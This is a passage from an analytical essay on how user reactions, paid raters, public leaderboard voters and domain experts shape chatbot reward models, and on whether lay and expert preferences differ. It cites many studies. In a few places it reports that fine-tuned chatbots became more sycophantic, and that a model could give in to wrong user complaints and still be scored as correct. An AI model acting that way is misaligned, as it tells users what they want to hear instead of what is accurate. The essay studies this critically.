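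The ratios could also lead a reward model to favour warm answers, even to questions about code. If a developer trains a model to predict approval of single answers, as Meta did with hearts, the model will learn that personal conversations tend to get approval and debugging sessions don't. That does little harm by itself, because training usually compares several answers to the same prompt, and the topic affects all of their scores equally. But if warm answers are common in personal conversations, the model may also learn to link warmth with approval, and then score a warmer answer about code higher.

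It also isn't clear which users in the self-expression topic are satisfied. The topic consists mostly of relationships and personal reflection, and games and role-play make up only about a sixth of it. Solveo reports that when the researchers sorted messages by intent instead, people who asked for information or advice were satisfied more often than people who were only expressing themselves. Someone who asks how to apologise to a sister would be counted under self-expression by topic but under asking by intent. The ratio of 7 to 1 may therefore reflect satisfaction with advice more than with companionship.

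These language-model labels are hard to validate if people can't tell from the next message whether a user was satisfied. In a check on 149 conversations from WildChat, human labellers barely agreed with one another about the quality of an exchange (kappa 0.13), according to an analysis of the methods behind *How People Use ChatGPT*.

Random mistakes would mostly shrink the measured gap between topics, so the true gap could be larger. Systematic mistakes are more worrying. A friendly conversation about a user's day contains many cheerful words even when the replies are poor, so a classifier that counted cheerful words as satisfaction would inflate the ratio for self-expression in particular.

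The study also compared the labels with direct feedback from users. National Review quotes the study's finding that asking messages rate higher on both measures, which gives some support for ranking asking above doing. It doesn't confirm the ranking of topics, which is the ranking relevant to casual and professional use.

Even a perfect measure of satisfaction would be a poor measure of accuracy, because users don't always notice mistakes. A programmer who runs faulty code sees the error within a minute and complains, but a tenant who gets a wrong answer about a deposit may thank the chatbot and find out months later, or never. Technical help could have a low ratio partly because its users are good at catching mistakes. If so, their complaints are some of the most useful data a company has. For the same reason, a high ratio on health or legal questions would be weak evidence that the answers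 were right.

### Longer conversations leave more traces

Any method that relies on the user's next message misses the last answer in each conversation. A nurse who gets the right dose and closes the window sends no follow-up, and neither does one who gives up.

Topics with longer conversations therefore supply more implicit feedback. In the Australian part of WildChat, *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* found that conversations were longest in tutoring and in health and self-care, averaging 3.13 turns in each. Relationships and personal reflection came next at 2.96, followed by creative ideas at 2.91 and personal writing at 2.57. If a turn is one message and its answer, an average tutoring conversation has 2.13 answers with a follow-up, compared with 1.57 for personal writing. Tutoring conversations would then have 36% more usable follow-ups than personal writing conversations, though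 they are only 22% longer.

This pattern doesn't fit the picture of idle chat crowding out everything else. The longest conversations are about study and health, where many people have a real need for a correct answer. They are still non-work conversations for the most part, and the person asking usually can't check the answer. But a reward model trained on follow-ups from these users would learn from students and worried patients at least as much as from people passing the time. (The figures come from one country and from people who agreed to share their chats, so the order may differ elsewhere.)

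### What users' corrections can teach

When people do write back, they often explain what went wrong. *Learning from Naturally Occurring Feedback* (2024) describes a method for extracting such remarks from chat logs and training a model on them. The resulting model outperformed the pretrained one in up to 78% of test cases. This is encouraging, but a pretrained model is a weak baseline, and the result doesn't show whether users' remarks work better than paid raters' judgments. Liu, Zhang and Choi later found gains on short questions but none on long, complex ones.

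In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue that such feedback is more useful than it seemed and that the usual tests fail to show its value. They began with 500 difficult questions, many about software, mathematics or logic, and a strong model's answers. A second model then planted one error in each answer, in four versions. In one example, the reply still read smoothly, but a database command meant to delete inactive users' accounts had lost its condition and would delete every account.

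The researchers then asked two models to improve the faulty answers, with or without a simulated complaint from a user. Gemini 3 Flash, the larger model, fixed 86.3% of the errors without the complaint and 95.6% with it. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, went from 42.7% to 77.9%. These are gains of about 9 and 35 percentage points. (The paper's introduction gives the upper figure as 32, but its detailed results support 35.)

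They repeated the test on 1,000 real complaints from ShareLM, a collection of open chat logs. The larger model resolved 70% without seeing the complaint and 89% after seeing it, while the smaller model's rate rose from 26% to 53%. So the complaints contained information that the models could not infer without them.

The results on real chats deserve less confidence than those on planted errors. An AI model judged whether each revision had resolved the problem, and its judgments matched human ones well for planted errors (a kappa of 0.81) but poorly for real complaints (0.24). The measure also favors revisions made with feedback, because it checks whether the revision addressed the complaint, and a model that has read the complaint will do that more often. A real user's complaint, unlike one about a planted error, may also be wrong, and a model that sycophantically gives in to it would still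 count as having resolved the issue.

The more troubling finding is that an AI judge often failed to recognise a successful correction. Don-Yehiya and colleagues picked out the cases where only the revision made with feedback had fixed the problem, so a good judge should always prefer it. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a stronger model, saw both revisions without the user's complaint. For planted errors, it chose the right one in 80.9% of the smaller model's cases but only 54.6% of the larger model's. For real complaints, the figures were 54% and 34%. The judge could also declare a tie, which counted as a failure, so it didn't necessarily pick the worse revision in the remaining cases.

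This may be because models are worse at spotting the errors that they are also worse at fixing. In a further test, Gemini 3 Flash, acting as the judge, was right 87.7% of the time on errors it could fix without help and 72.2% on errors it could fix only after a complaint.

This matters for professional use because developers now use AI judges for much of the evaluation that people once did. An AI judge's errors, such as overlooking a missing condition in a database command, will occur where a competent user's help would have been most useful. If companies exclude most business conversations and replace them with AI judgments, they could lose corrections that only a practitioner would make. The experiment weakens the case for treating users' remarks as noise, but it doesn't establish that this loss would occur, since the researchers used feedback to revise answers and didn't train a reward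 model on it.

Not every correction should go into training, however. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a model to classify whether each real complaint would apply to everyone who asked the same question, and it labeled only 47.9% as general. A human reviewer agreed with 86.1% of the labels in a sample. In one of the paper's examples of a personal complaint, someone asks for a pasta recipe and only then mentions that it should be vegan. Training on this complaint as a general lesson would teach the model to leave out cheese for everyone.

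About half of the complaints seem to depend on something particular to the user, which gives a direct but rough estimate of how common hidden context is in this kind of data. A filter that removes such complaints might discard the one about vegan pasta, but also a nurse's reply, "I need the dose by weight", because it too states a personal requirement. Discarding the nurse's reply would keep a nurse's preferences from affecting answers for general users, but it would also remove some of the evidence of what nurses need.

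### The missing weights

Even when a company has permission to use a conversation and the user reacted clearly, the conversation may still have no effect on a reward model. OpenAI lists employees and red teamers (people who try to provoke failures) as sources of human feedback alongside its trainers and users, but again doesn't give the proportions. Anthropic explains in its documents when it may use a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, but not how much weight that rating gets relative to a paid rater's choice.

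The weight given to predicted hearts can decide which answer gets the higher combined score. Meta's researchers used weights of 0.7 for helpfulness and either 0.1 or 0.3 for hearts. Two answers might be equally safe, with the plainer one scoring 0.1 higher for helpfulness and the friendlier one scoring 0.5 higher on predicted hearts. The plainer answer then gains 0.07 from helpfulness. With the same users, clicks and skew in the data, the friendlier answer gains 0.05 from hearts at the lower weight, so it scores lower overall, and 0.15 at the higher weight, so it scores higher. OpenAI and Anthropic have not published the weights needed to repeat this calculation for ChatGPT or Claude.

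## Who the users and the paid raters are

A company that gives users' reactions little weight gets most of its judgments from paid raters and AI judges instead. Whether this helps professionals depends on who the raters are and how far their preferences differ from the users'. Much less is known about a third group, voters on public comparison sites.

### ChatGPT's users

About 80% of ChatGPT's first users had typically masculine first names, according to Quartz. By June 2025, more than half of weekly users had typically feminine ones. Rijo reports that the share of messages sent by users with feminine names also rose, from 42.2% in July 2024 to 51.8% in September 2026.

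The users are still young but getting older. Adults aged 18 to 24 sent 30.6% of messages in September 2026, down from 39.3% in July 2024. The share sent by people aged 65 and over tripled over the same period, but only to 2.7%. According to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), the share sent by people over 35 rose in nearly every country within a year, and by more than ten percentage points in France and Czechia. India's users are younger than the world average, and OpenAI's *How India uses ChatGPT* reports that 18-to-24-year-olds send the largest share of messages there.

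The even split between feminine and masculine names is an average across countries that vary widely. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) lists Brazil, Colombia, Poland and Namibia among the countries where users' names skew most feminine, and Pakistan, Bangladesh, Angola and Mali among those where they skew most masculine. More than half of active users write mainly in a language other than English, most often Spanish, Portuguese or Arabic.

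OpenAI doesn't collect users' gender, so it infers gender from first names. In the first Signals release, OpenAI used a name only if more than 95% of people with that name are of one gender, which would exclude most people called Alex or Robin. The 51.8% therefore describes only messages from people with clearly gendered names. Users report their own ages, and some presumably lie.

Signals splits messages by country, age, type of name and subscription plan, but not by the user's occupation or education. This is a larger gap for comparing casual and professional use, because Signals can't show, for example, how many of the 18-to-24-year-olds are student nurses.

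### From forty contractors to thousands of raters

In 2022, OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, on the judgments of roughly 40 contractors, who each supplied about 2.5% of the data on average. In the same year, Anthropic published a dataset of judgments about helpfulness and harmlessness from 115 crowdworkers.

Two later public datasets have many more people. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) hired 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India for Meta's Community Alignment dataset, described in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. The table uses Zhang and colleagues' counts, and the averages in the last row are calculated from them.

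| | Anthropic (2022) | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Comparisons not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
| Average comparisons per rater | 1,473 | 18 | 65 |

Anthropic's public data doesn't identify which rater made which choice, and only one person judged each prompt, so nobody can tell from it whether an odd choice reflects one rater's taste or a common view. The other two datasets keep an anonymous identifier for each rater, and in Community Alignment at least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts.

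PRISM's participants earned £9 an hour, while Community Alignment's raters earned between $28 and $90, depending on their country and education. But education is only a rough guide to who can judge an answer, since a lawyer with two degrees may know nothing about drug doses.

Developers have also begun to hire doctors, lawyers and engineers to judge answers in their own fields, but the share of preference data these experts provide isn't public. A large company could afford this on a modest scale. If a doctor earned $150 an hour and spent ten minutes on each comparison, 10,000 comparisons would cost $250,000. At the same rate, the 26 million pairs behind the Skywork reward models would cost $650 million, so a developer would have to choose which questions to send to doctors.

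### What PRISM's raters judged

PRISM's participants came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid studies. The researchers recruited 300 people in Britain and 300 in the United States, matching each sample to the census by age, gender and ethnicity. They set quotas for the rest of the world so that no region would dominate. Even so, the participants were disproportionately white, Western and educated, and all spoke English.

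Each participant filled in a survey and then held about six conversations. They typed an opening message, read answers from up to four of 21 language models, and rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The researchers wanted disagreement, so they asked for two conversations about the participant's values, two about something controversial, and two about anything. The conversations on any topic produced more questions about recipes, travel and popular culture.

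The ranking of the models depended on who rated them and on the topic. Compared with its overall rank, one model dropped seven places among participants from Asia, and another gained seven among those from Africa. One model did well in controversial conversations but not in open ones, while Claude 2 did the reverse. However, rankings based on only 100 people were very noisy, so some of the movement in smaller groups may be chance.

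No model was close to being everyone's favorite. In the American sample, people chose the most popular model first only 45% of the time when it appeared with up to three others.

Kirk and colleagues then simulated what happens when a small group chooses one model for everyone. When the group was 100 white Americans, average satisfaction across the whole American sample was, if anything, slightly higher than when it was 100 representative Americans. But people who weren't white were worse off. Professional users of a consumer chatbot could be worse off in the same way, because work accounts for a minority of messages. A developer who tracked only average satisfaction might see it rise while answers got worse for professionals such as nurses.

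The survey gives some reason to doubt that people want very different things. Most participants agreed that factuality, fluency and helpfulness were important, with average ratings between 86 and 89 out of 100. Ratings for whether a chatbot should share their values averaged 54 and varied much more. But participants' ratings were only weakly related to the reasons they later gave for choosing an answer.

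PRISM instructed the models to keep their answers to 50 words or fewer, so that length wouldn't sway the ratings. This also limits what the data can show, particularly about professional use. The detailed answer about paracetamol that the nurse preferred would barely fit, so PRISM can't show whether some people want that much detail and others don't.

### Preferences that the choices don't reveal

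Before collecting Community Alignment, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people through the polling company YouGov, with nationally representative samples in the same five countries. Each person saw 20 everyday questions and chose among four answers to each. For most questions, two answers leaned towards opposing values, one was balanced, and one was an ordinary answer from a Llama model. For example, a person who writes "I'm struggling with a loss" might prefer comfort that draws on religious faith or comfort that doesn't.

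People's choices varied widely within every country. But when 21 language models answered the same questions in English, almost all of their answers leaned towards secular values and individual self-expression, which matched only 41% of people's preferences.

This uniformity limits what a preference dataset can contain, because raters can only choose among the answers they see. In 60% to 80% of cases, the models didn't produce one answer with traditional values, or one that stressed security, in a set of four. When the researchers asked a single model to write four answers that represented diverse values, the share of sets with at least one traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with at least one that stressed security rose from 30% to 53%.

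They also tested whether a wider choice of answers made a difference in training. A language model acted as a rater with a particular set of values and picked the answers that best fitted them. Chatbots fine-tuned on its choices among ordinary answers hardly moved towards those values. Those fine-tuned on its choices among the more varied answers beat the original chatbot roughly 70% to 90% of the time, with the same model as judge.

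The experiment was about values, but the same problem could easily arise with professional detail. If a chatbot offers a nurse two short, friendly answers that both omit the minimum interval between doses, the nurse's choice can't show that the interval matters. Hiring more nurses wouldn't help unless the developer also gave them better answers to choose from.

### Voters on public sites

Anyone can vote on Arena, and its voters are anonymous. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026), Petrova, Gordon and Blindow criticise it for relying on whoever turns up and for judgments based on very short conversations. They work for Prolific, which makes money by finding paid participants, so they have a commercial interest in this criticism. The criticism is still fair, because Arena can't correct for an unrepresentative mix of voters without knowing who they are.

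The available evidence suggests that Arena's users lean towards technical work. Kirk and colleagues describe Arena's data as drawn from a narrow community and dominated by coding and other practical tasks. When they applied their ranking method to that data, GPT models did much better than in PRISM. If this description is right, a developer who adds Arena votes to reactions from ChatGPT users, who seldom ask for technical help, would give more weight to programmers' preferences but do little to represent groups such as nurses or tenants.

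In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied how companies use the site, using data on two million votes and 243 models. They found that a few companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. Publishing only the best score inflates the result even if all the versions are equally good, because each score is partly luck.

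The companies also received very different amounts of data. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI got 20.4% of it and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with publicly available weights shared 29.7%. To measure how much such data helps, they trained models with different amounts of it. Raising its share of the training mix from zero to 70% increased the win rate on ArenaHard, a test made of questions like those on the site, from 23.5% to 49.9%.

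That is a large improvement on questions from the same source as the training data. The result is consistent with the concern that a chatbot can become tuned to one group of people and their questions, but it doesn't show that the chatbot got worse for anyone else.

Some of the researchers work for Cohere, a company that competes on the leaderboard, and they started the study after noticing that their model appeared in few votes. They told Arena's organisers about the imbalance in November 2024, and the next month the organisers promised in a published policy to show models at a consistent rate. The researchers still saw differences afterwards. They recommended that Arena publish every score and limit private testing, for instance to three versions at a time. The organisers disputed parts of the paper when it came out.

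### How much age, gender and country explain

Petrova and colleagues had 23,404 people in Britain and the United States talk to two anonymous models at once, on a topic of their choice, and pick the better one. Among the 28 models ranked, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political affiliation and 1.3 for ethnicity. One model from the French company Mistral came first among Americans under 35 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. In Britain, it came second in the younger group and tenth in the older one.

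These shifts are smaller than they sound, because many of the lower-ranked models were too close together to distinguish in the study. A slight difference in taste could therefore move a model several places.

Balancing a dataset by age may not change a reward model much either. Suppose, for example, that 60% of people under 65 prefer answer A and that people aged 65 and over are evenly split. If the older group supplies 2.7% of the votes, which is its share of ChatGPT messages, A gets 59.7% of all votes. If a developer raised the group's share to 20%, A would get 58%.

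Studies in which everyone judges the same items tend to find modest differences between demographic groups. In *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (2023), 262 people rated how offensive online comments were. Women's ratings differed from men's by 0.02 points, against a baseline of about 2, which could easily be chance. The largest effect listed for race was 0.41 points, for Hispanic or Latino raters, which isn't trivial. Differences between groups may well be larger when people judge a chatbot's answers rather than offensive comments.

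Relevant experience may predict people's ratings better than demographics do. In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025), people rated answers written by chatbots and by therapists. Their age, gender and education didn't significantly predict their ratings, but having been in therapy did. The researchers warn that their sample was limited, so they could have missed real demographic effects.

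Even a real difference between groups is weak evidence about any one member. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023) is named after the mistake of inferring what an individual thinks from their group's average.

Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, skipped demographic groups and looked for individual taste directly. Their reward model gives an answer a score made of two parts:

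score for user u = shared score + personal adjustment for user u

The researchers fitted the new model's shared part and its personal adjustments to some of each person's choices, then predicted the rest. For 200 raters from Community Alignment, an existing reward model predicted 64% of the choices correctly. The shared part raised this to 67%. The personal adjustments added less than a tenth of a percentage point, and the researchers found no reliable benefit from them in PRISM either.

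The method does work when individual tastes are strong. With artificial users who often wanted opposite things, a user's own adjustment predicted that user's choices 40 percentage points better than another user's adjustment did. When Eldagla and colleagues inserted a strong artificial preference into PRISM, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. They caution that the data could still contain weaker preferences, or ones that their model represents badly.

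About a third of the real choices remained unpredictable, and some of this must be because raters were inconsistent. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) identifies 44 cases in PRISM where the same person gave the same answer to the same question ratings 15 to 90 points apart. The researchers searched for large gaps, so these cases don't show how common such gaps are.

Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) found similar evidence in *PRISM-X*, an experiment with real users. They invited 530 of the original participants back after two years to talk to four chatbots without knowing which was which. One chatbot was trained on everyone's pooled preferences, and another was also trained on the participant's own. People preferred both to an ordinary Llama model, but they liked the personalised version only marginally more than the pooled one.

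Both fine-tuned chatbots also became more sycophantic and more likely to build a relationship with the user. The preferences used to fine-tune them came from paid participants whom the researchers had chosen for their diversity, which suggests that casual app users aren't the only source of such behaviour. Replacing users' clicks with ratings from a balanced panel wouldn't necessarily remove it.

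These results make it less likely that a few demographic labels would fix a reward model, but they don't rule out a difference between casual and professional use. Eldagla and colleagues looked for preferences that stay the same for a person across questions. If a nurse's preferences differ between casual and professional use, the adjustment for that nurse could be close to zero even though the differences are real.

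### How many nurses are in a representative sample

A sample that matches the public by age, gender and ethnicity contains very few members of any one profession. Suppose one adult in a hundred is a nurse. PRISM's American sample of 300 would include about three nurses, and Petrova and colleagues' study would include about 234.

Even 234 nurses wouldn't provide much evidence about nursing. Health was the topic of 12.9% of the conversations in that study. If nurses chose it as often as everyone else, they would have about 30 conversations about health, spread over 378 possible pairs of models. Many of those conversations would probably be about the nurse's own sleep or diet.

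The same conversations were also a poor test of safety. When participants compared models on trust, ethics and safety, 65% of the comparisons ended in a tie, compared with 10% when they chose an overall winner. Petrova and colleagues suggest that ordinary conversations seldom give people a reason to notice such differences, and they recommend separate tests for high-stakes situations. To learn what nurses prefer at work, a developer would have to recruit nurses and give them questions from a ward.

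## Whether experts and lay people prefer different answers

Recruiting experts such as nurses to judge answers is worth the expense only if they would choose differently from lay people. The obvious test is to show both groups the same answers, without saying who wrote them, and count how often they make the same choice. Few studies do exactly that. Some collect votes only from experts, and others ask the two groups different questions.

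### Three reasons to pick the wrong answer

Suppose a man with a cold is already taking the maximum daily dose of paracetamol and asks a chatbot whether he can add a cold remedy. Answer A is sympathetic but wrongly describes the remedy as mild enough to take as well. The correct answer, B, is terse: "No. The remedy also contains paracetamol." A nurse would pick B, but the man might pick A for any of three reasons.

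He may not realise that A is wrong. If so, he should switch to B once he reads the ingredients on the packet. He may suspect that B is more reliable but care more about tone, in which case he should switch if the chatbot gives B's advice in a friendlier way. Or he may want something B doesn't offer, such as permission to take the remedy and get through a day at work, in which case neither the packet nor a friendlier version of B would change his mind.

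A reward model can learn to prefer the right answer even if some voters don't know which one it is. Suppose a quarter of voters know about the ingredient and always pick B, while the rest choose at random. B gets 25% of the votes plus half of the other 75%, or 62.5%, so the model learns to score it higher. But if the rest pick the warmer answer 70% of the time, B gets only 47.5%, and the model learns to score the wrong answer higher. Missed errors therefore distort the model's scores most when voters also like some other quality that wrong answers tend to have.

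### Errors that lay people miss

People often fail to notice a fault even when asked to look for it. Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, had GPT-5.6 reply to Reddit posts from people who were venting or asking for advice. It replied once without special instructions, once as a close friend and once as a therapist. The researchers studied "endorsement", meaning agreement with the writer's own account of what happened or who was to blame. An endorsing reply can sound supportive while reinforcing a one-sided view of a quarrel.

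Two raters from a university counselling programme coded 60 of the replies, and 94 American adults judged a slightly larger set that included those 60. By majority vote, the lay raters identified 18 (60%) of the 30 instances of endorsement that both trained raters had found. With only 30 instances, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 75%.

The trained raters also had trouble agreeing on endorsement, with a weighted kappa of only 0.40, compared with 0.80 on whether a reply soothed the writer. The lay raters didn't prefer endorsement. The friend's replies contained more of it than the therapist's, yet the two got almost the same score for helpfulness, 2.87 and 2.78 out of 4. Ratings like these wouldn't teach a reward model to start or stop taking the user's side. Chi and colleagues also point out that endorsement can be appropriate, for instance when someone has been treated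 unfairly.

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi et al., 2026) asked five physicians and ten lay people to rate the same 90 answers, written by three chatbots in response to 30 questions from a medical forum. The physicians saw clear differences between the chatbots and rated ChatGPT highest on accuracy, while the lay people liked all three about equally. The ChatGPT answers that physicians found more accurate and complete were harder for lay people to understand, but lay people put more trust in the Gemini answers that physicians found more accurate.

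The sample was tiny, and the two groups answered different questions. The physicians rated accuracy and potential harm, while the lay people rated trust and ease of understanding, so some of the contrast may come from the questionnaire. The researchers also limited Claude's answers to 300 tokens, which may have lowered its completeness scores.

An older experiment with more people found that lay people accepted answers that physicians doubted. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) used answers from GPT-3, a far weaker model than today's. Four physicians sorted the answers by accuracy, and 96 lay people then judged a selection of them mixed with answers from doctors. The lay people judged as valid 95% of the accurate AI answers, 87% of the inaccurate ones and 81% of the doctors' answers.

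The label "inaccurate" is harsh, because an answer received it if three physicians said "maybe" and one said "yes". The physicians also seem to have known that a machine wrote the answers. Physicians who knew the source rated AI answers lower, while six others who rated blind saw no significant difference between AI answers and doctors' answers. So lay people rated doubtful answers almost as highly as good ones, which is less alarming than rating dangerous answers highly.

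The evidence from law is less direct. Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024), in *Objection Overruled!*, showed people in Britain advice from ChatGPT and from lawyers on 18 legal problems and asked how confident they would feel acting on it. Fifty participants who didn't know the source rated ChatGPT's advice 7.23 out of 9 and the lawyers' advice 6.74. A repeat with 78 people found a smaller gap, 7.08 to 6.82. Another 50 people who knew the source showed no significant preference.

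One of the legal problems shows how AI advice can be easier to accept. A user asked about a ticket under "the Road Traffic Offenses law". ChatGPT repeated this name and explained the offence, whereas the lawyer inferred that the ticket probably came under the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984. But no lawyers rated the advice, so the study can't show which answer they would have chosen.

*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested several models on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal, which hears disputes over public contracts. When examiners graded the written test, every model scored zero for its use of legal provisions but did exceptionally well on style and language. A client who can judge only the style would get a good impression. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) likewise reports that evaluators became worse at recognising errors as answers became more fluent and plausible.

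Replacing lay voters with AI judges might not bring preference data closer to expert judgment. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) gave eight models contract questions that lay people and legal professionals had already answered. Most of the models gave answers closer to those of the lay people, who tended to think courts would enforce hidden fees even when the fees were unfair.

### When people seem to want something else

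*Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict* (Raghunath, Thies and Jain, 2026) comes closest to testing the three reasons against one another. Its participants, 100 adults in Bangalore, saw pairs of chatbot conversations about a cold, a toddler's diarrhoea and a tension headache. Both chatbots made the same correct diagnosis. One recommended the treatment in medical guidelines, such as rest and fluids for the cold. The other recommended what many Indian patients are used to, such as antibiotics.

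Of the 100 participants, 54 chose the wrong treatment for at least two of the three illnesses, which is statistically indistinguishable from an even split. But 72% of participants without a degree preferred the wrong treatments, compared with 36% of those with one. Many participants said they expected medical advice to end in a prescription, and one said that "action is better than doing nothing."

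These participants do seem to have wanted something else from the answer. The researchers then added a line of explanation to the correct treatment, for example that antibiotics treat bacterial infections and not the common cold. Among 100 new participants, 85% preferred the chatbot with the correct treatment. For many people, then, the wish for antibiotics probably rested on a mistaken belief about what antibiotics do. (The wrong treatment never came with an explanation, so some participants may simply have liked the chatbot that gave a reason.)

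Tone is also harder to separate from content than the paracetamol example suggests. Some participants called the chatbot that prescribed antibiotics "more empathetic" and "more human", although the conversations were otherwise nearly identical. They apparently found it warmer because it gave them what they expected. A developer who saw only the warmth ratings might try to make the other chatbot sound warmer, although adding a line about bacteria would help more.

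A friendlier correction can also fail. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) measured whether crowdworkers came to see false statements as less accurate after reading chatbot replies to them. Most forms of correction did not reliably have this effect. The replies included hints without a plain denial, and hints that followed some agreement with the user. If the paracetamol answer began by praising the man for looking after himself and then mentioned that some remedies share ingredients, he might not notice that the answer was no.

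### Tastes that experts share with the public

Clinicians care about presentation too. *MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of Arena in which clinicians vote on answers to their own questions. By November 2025, 357 clinicians had cast 1,571 votes, but only 153 of these came with a reason. About a third of the reasons concerned depth and detail, a fifth accuracy, and a tenth references or current guidelines.

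Clinicians may still value accuracy more than detail, because when both answers are accurate, something else has to decide the vote. The reasons also varied with the task. Clarity made up 60% of the reasons given for questions about communicating with patients, and detail made up 75% for paperwork, though some of these groups must be very small.

The winning answers had a median length of 4,386 characters, and the losing ones 3,804. Clinicians also favoured bold text, but not lists. When Wu and colleagues accounted for formatting and for which model wrote the answer, length no longer had a significant effect. Clinicians may still prefer long answers, because a model that always writes at length could get part of its rating from length. Correcting for style barely changed the ranking of the models, although the top two swapped places with others nearby.

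The researchers warn that clinicians might also vote for persuasive but incorrect answers, and nobody checked whether the winning answers were correct. However, the clinicians spent a median of 55 seconds on each pair of answers, while Wu and colleagues say that visitors to the general Arena site typically spend a few seconds.

*A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering* (2023) is an early comparison of expert and public preferences for long answers on other subjects. Experts hired from seven fields chose between pairs of answers. In some pairs, both answers were written by people and had received different numbers of upvotes. Biologists preferred the more popular answer 77% of the time, physicists 50% and the one computing expert 40%. Random choice would give 50%, so popularity helped predict expert preference in biology but not in physics, though each field had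 only one to three experts.

Experts may differ more from the public when the chatbot doesn't know the answer. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), most scholars preferred that the system admit it lacked information rather than attempt an answer that might be unreliable. Users of Meta's assistant seldom left a heart on a refusal. But the two groups saw different answers, and a scholar could value an honest refusal without giving it a heart.

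### How often experts agree with one another

If two physicians agree on 75% of pairs, and a physician and a lay person agree on 65%, the gap to explain is 10 percentage points, not 35. Studies of expert judgment help set the baseline for how often experts agree with each other.

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgments from OpenAI's HealthBench, in which physicians decide whether a chatbot's answer meets a given criterion. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) had two law graduates compare arguments written by different models. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared people with different levels of expertise on a simpler task, labelling texts.

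| Who judged | Task | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians (Borgohain and Mariathas) | Does the answer meet the criterion? | Unanimous in 77.5% of cases, usually with two judges |
| Two law graduates (*Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*) | Which argument is more likely to persuade a judge? | 56% of 180 pairs |
| Subject experts (*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*) | Which label fits the text? | 93% on easy texts, 60% on hard ones |
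| Experts in biology, physics and economics (*A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*) | Which long answer is better? | Kappa of 0.52, 0.50 and 0.40 |

The physicians agreed in 77.5% of cases, but they said yes 77% of the time, and two physicians saying yes at random at that rate would agree in about 65% of cases. Differences in how strict the physicians were accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in their judgments. Most of the variation was specific to the case, and none of the features that Borgohain and Mariathas tested explained much of it.

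One of those features is relevant to hidden context. When a question lacked information or had ambiguous wording, the odds of disagreement were about 2.5 times as high as when nothing was uncertain. Real medical uncertainty made no difference. Missing context still accounted for only about 3% of the variation. If a question about a dose leaves out the patient's weight, two nurses may disagree because each has imagined a different patient, and asking for the weight would help more than hiring a third nurse.

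Physicians disagreed mostly about borderline answers. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical test, found the same and describes typical cases as broadly plausible answers that leave out an explicit emergency threshold, a restriction on a drug or a follow-up plan. Such disagreement is a reason to doubt that a single expert's vote can settle a choice between two decent answers, but not to doubt expert judgment on the cold remedy, where one answer contains a plain error.

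The labelling study also suggests that attention, as well as knowledge, explains the gap between experts and crowdworkers. On easy texts, crowdworkers agreed much less than experts did, but attentive non-experts did about as well as the experts. A casual user's hurried vote may therefore differ from a nurse's partly because the nurse read both answers to the end. A developer could fix that part of the problem with careful lay raters, who are cheaper than nurses, but they would still need to look up what is in the cold remedy.

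### Agreement on models and agreement on answers

Experts and lay people can rank models identically while disagreeing on which answer is better for about half of the questions. Suppose both groups compare two models on 100 questions and each prefers the first model's answer on 60 of them, so both rank the first model higher. If their choices are otherwise unrelated, they will both pick the first model on about 36 questions and the second on about 16, so they will agree on only about 52.

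The two law graduates came close to this. They agreed on just over half of the pairs, yet both rated GPT-5.1 highest overall. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), which tested a benchmark for research assistants against experts' choices, concludes that overall preferences are useful for comparing whole systems but not for judging single answers. Even the comparison of systems depended on which ones were included. The correlation between the benchmark's scores and the experts' preferences was 0.40 across all the systems and 0.70 when one was left out.

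A reward model learns from individual comparisons, so a close match between expert and lay leaderboards would be weak evidence that lay votes can replace expert ones. A mismatch would also be weak evidence that they can't, because nearly equal models can change places even when the two groups agree on most answers.

Arena added an expert ranking in November 2025, based on the hardest prompts from expert users. Arena's *Studying the Frontier* compares it with the ranking on general prompts for 139 models, after correcting for style, and concludes that expert prompts do more to separate the best models. Expert prompts could do this without changing the models' order. Arena also ranks models on prompts associated with particular occupations. In both cases the questions change along with the voters, so a model could move because it handles hard questions badly (prompt shift) or because experts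 want a different kind of answer (preference shift). The occupational rankings may also include votes from lay people, such as a tenant asking about law.

Satisfying expert users is one of the gaps that remain despite rising scores, according to *What Do Models Still Suck At?* (Gostev, 2026), a talk from Arena's staff based partly on the site's data.

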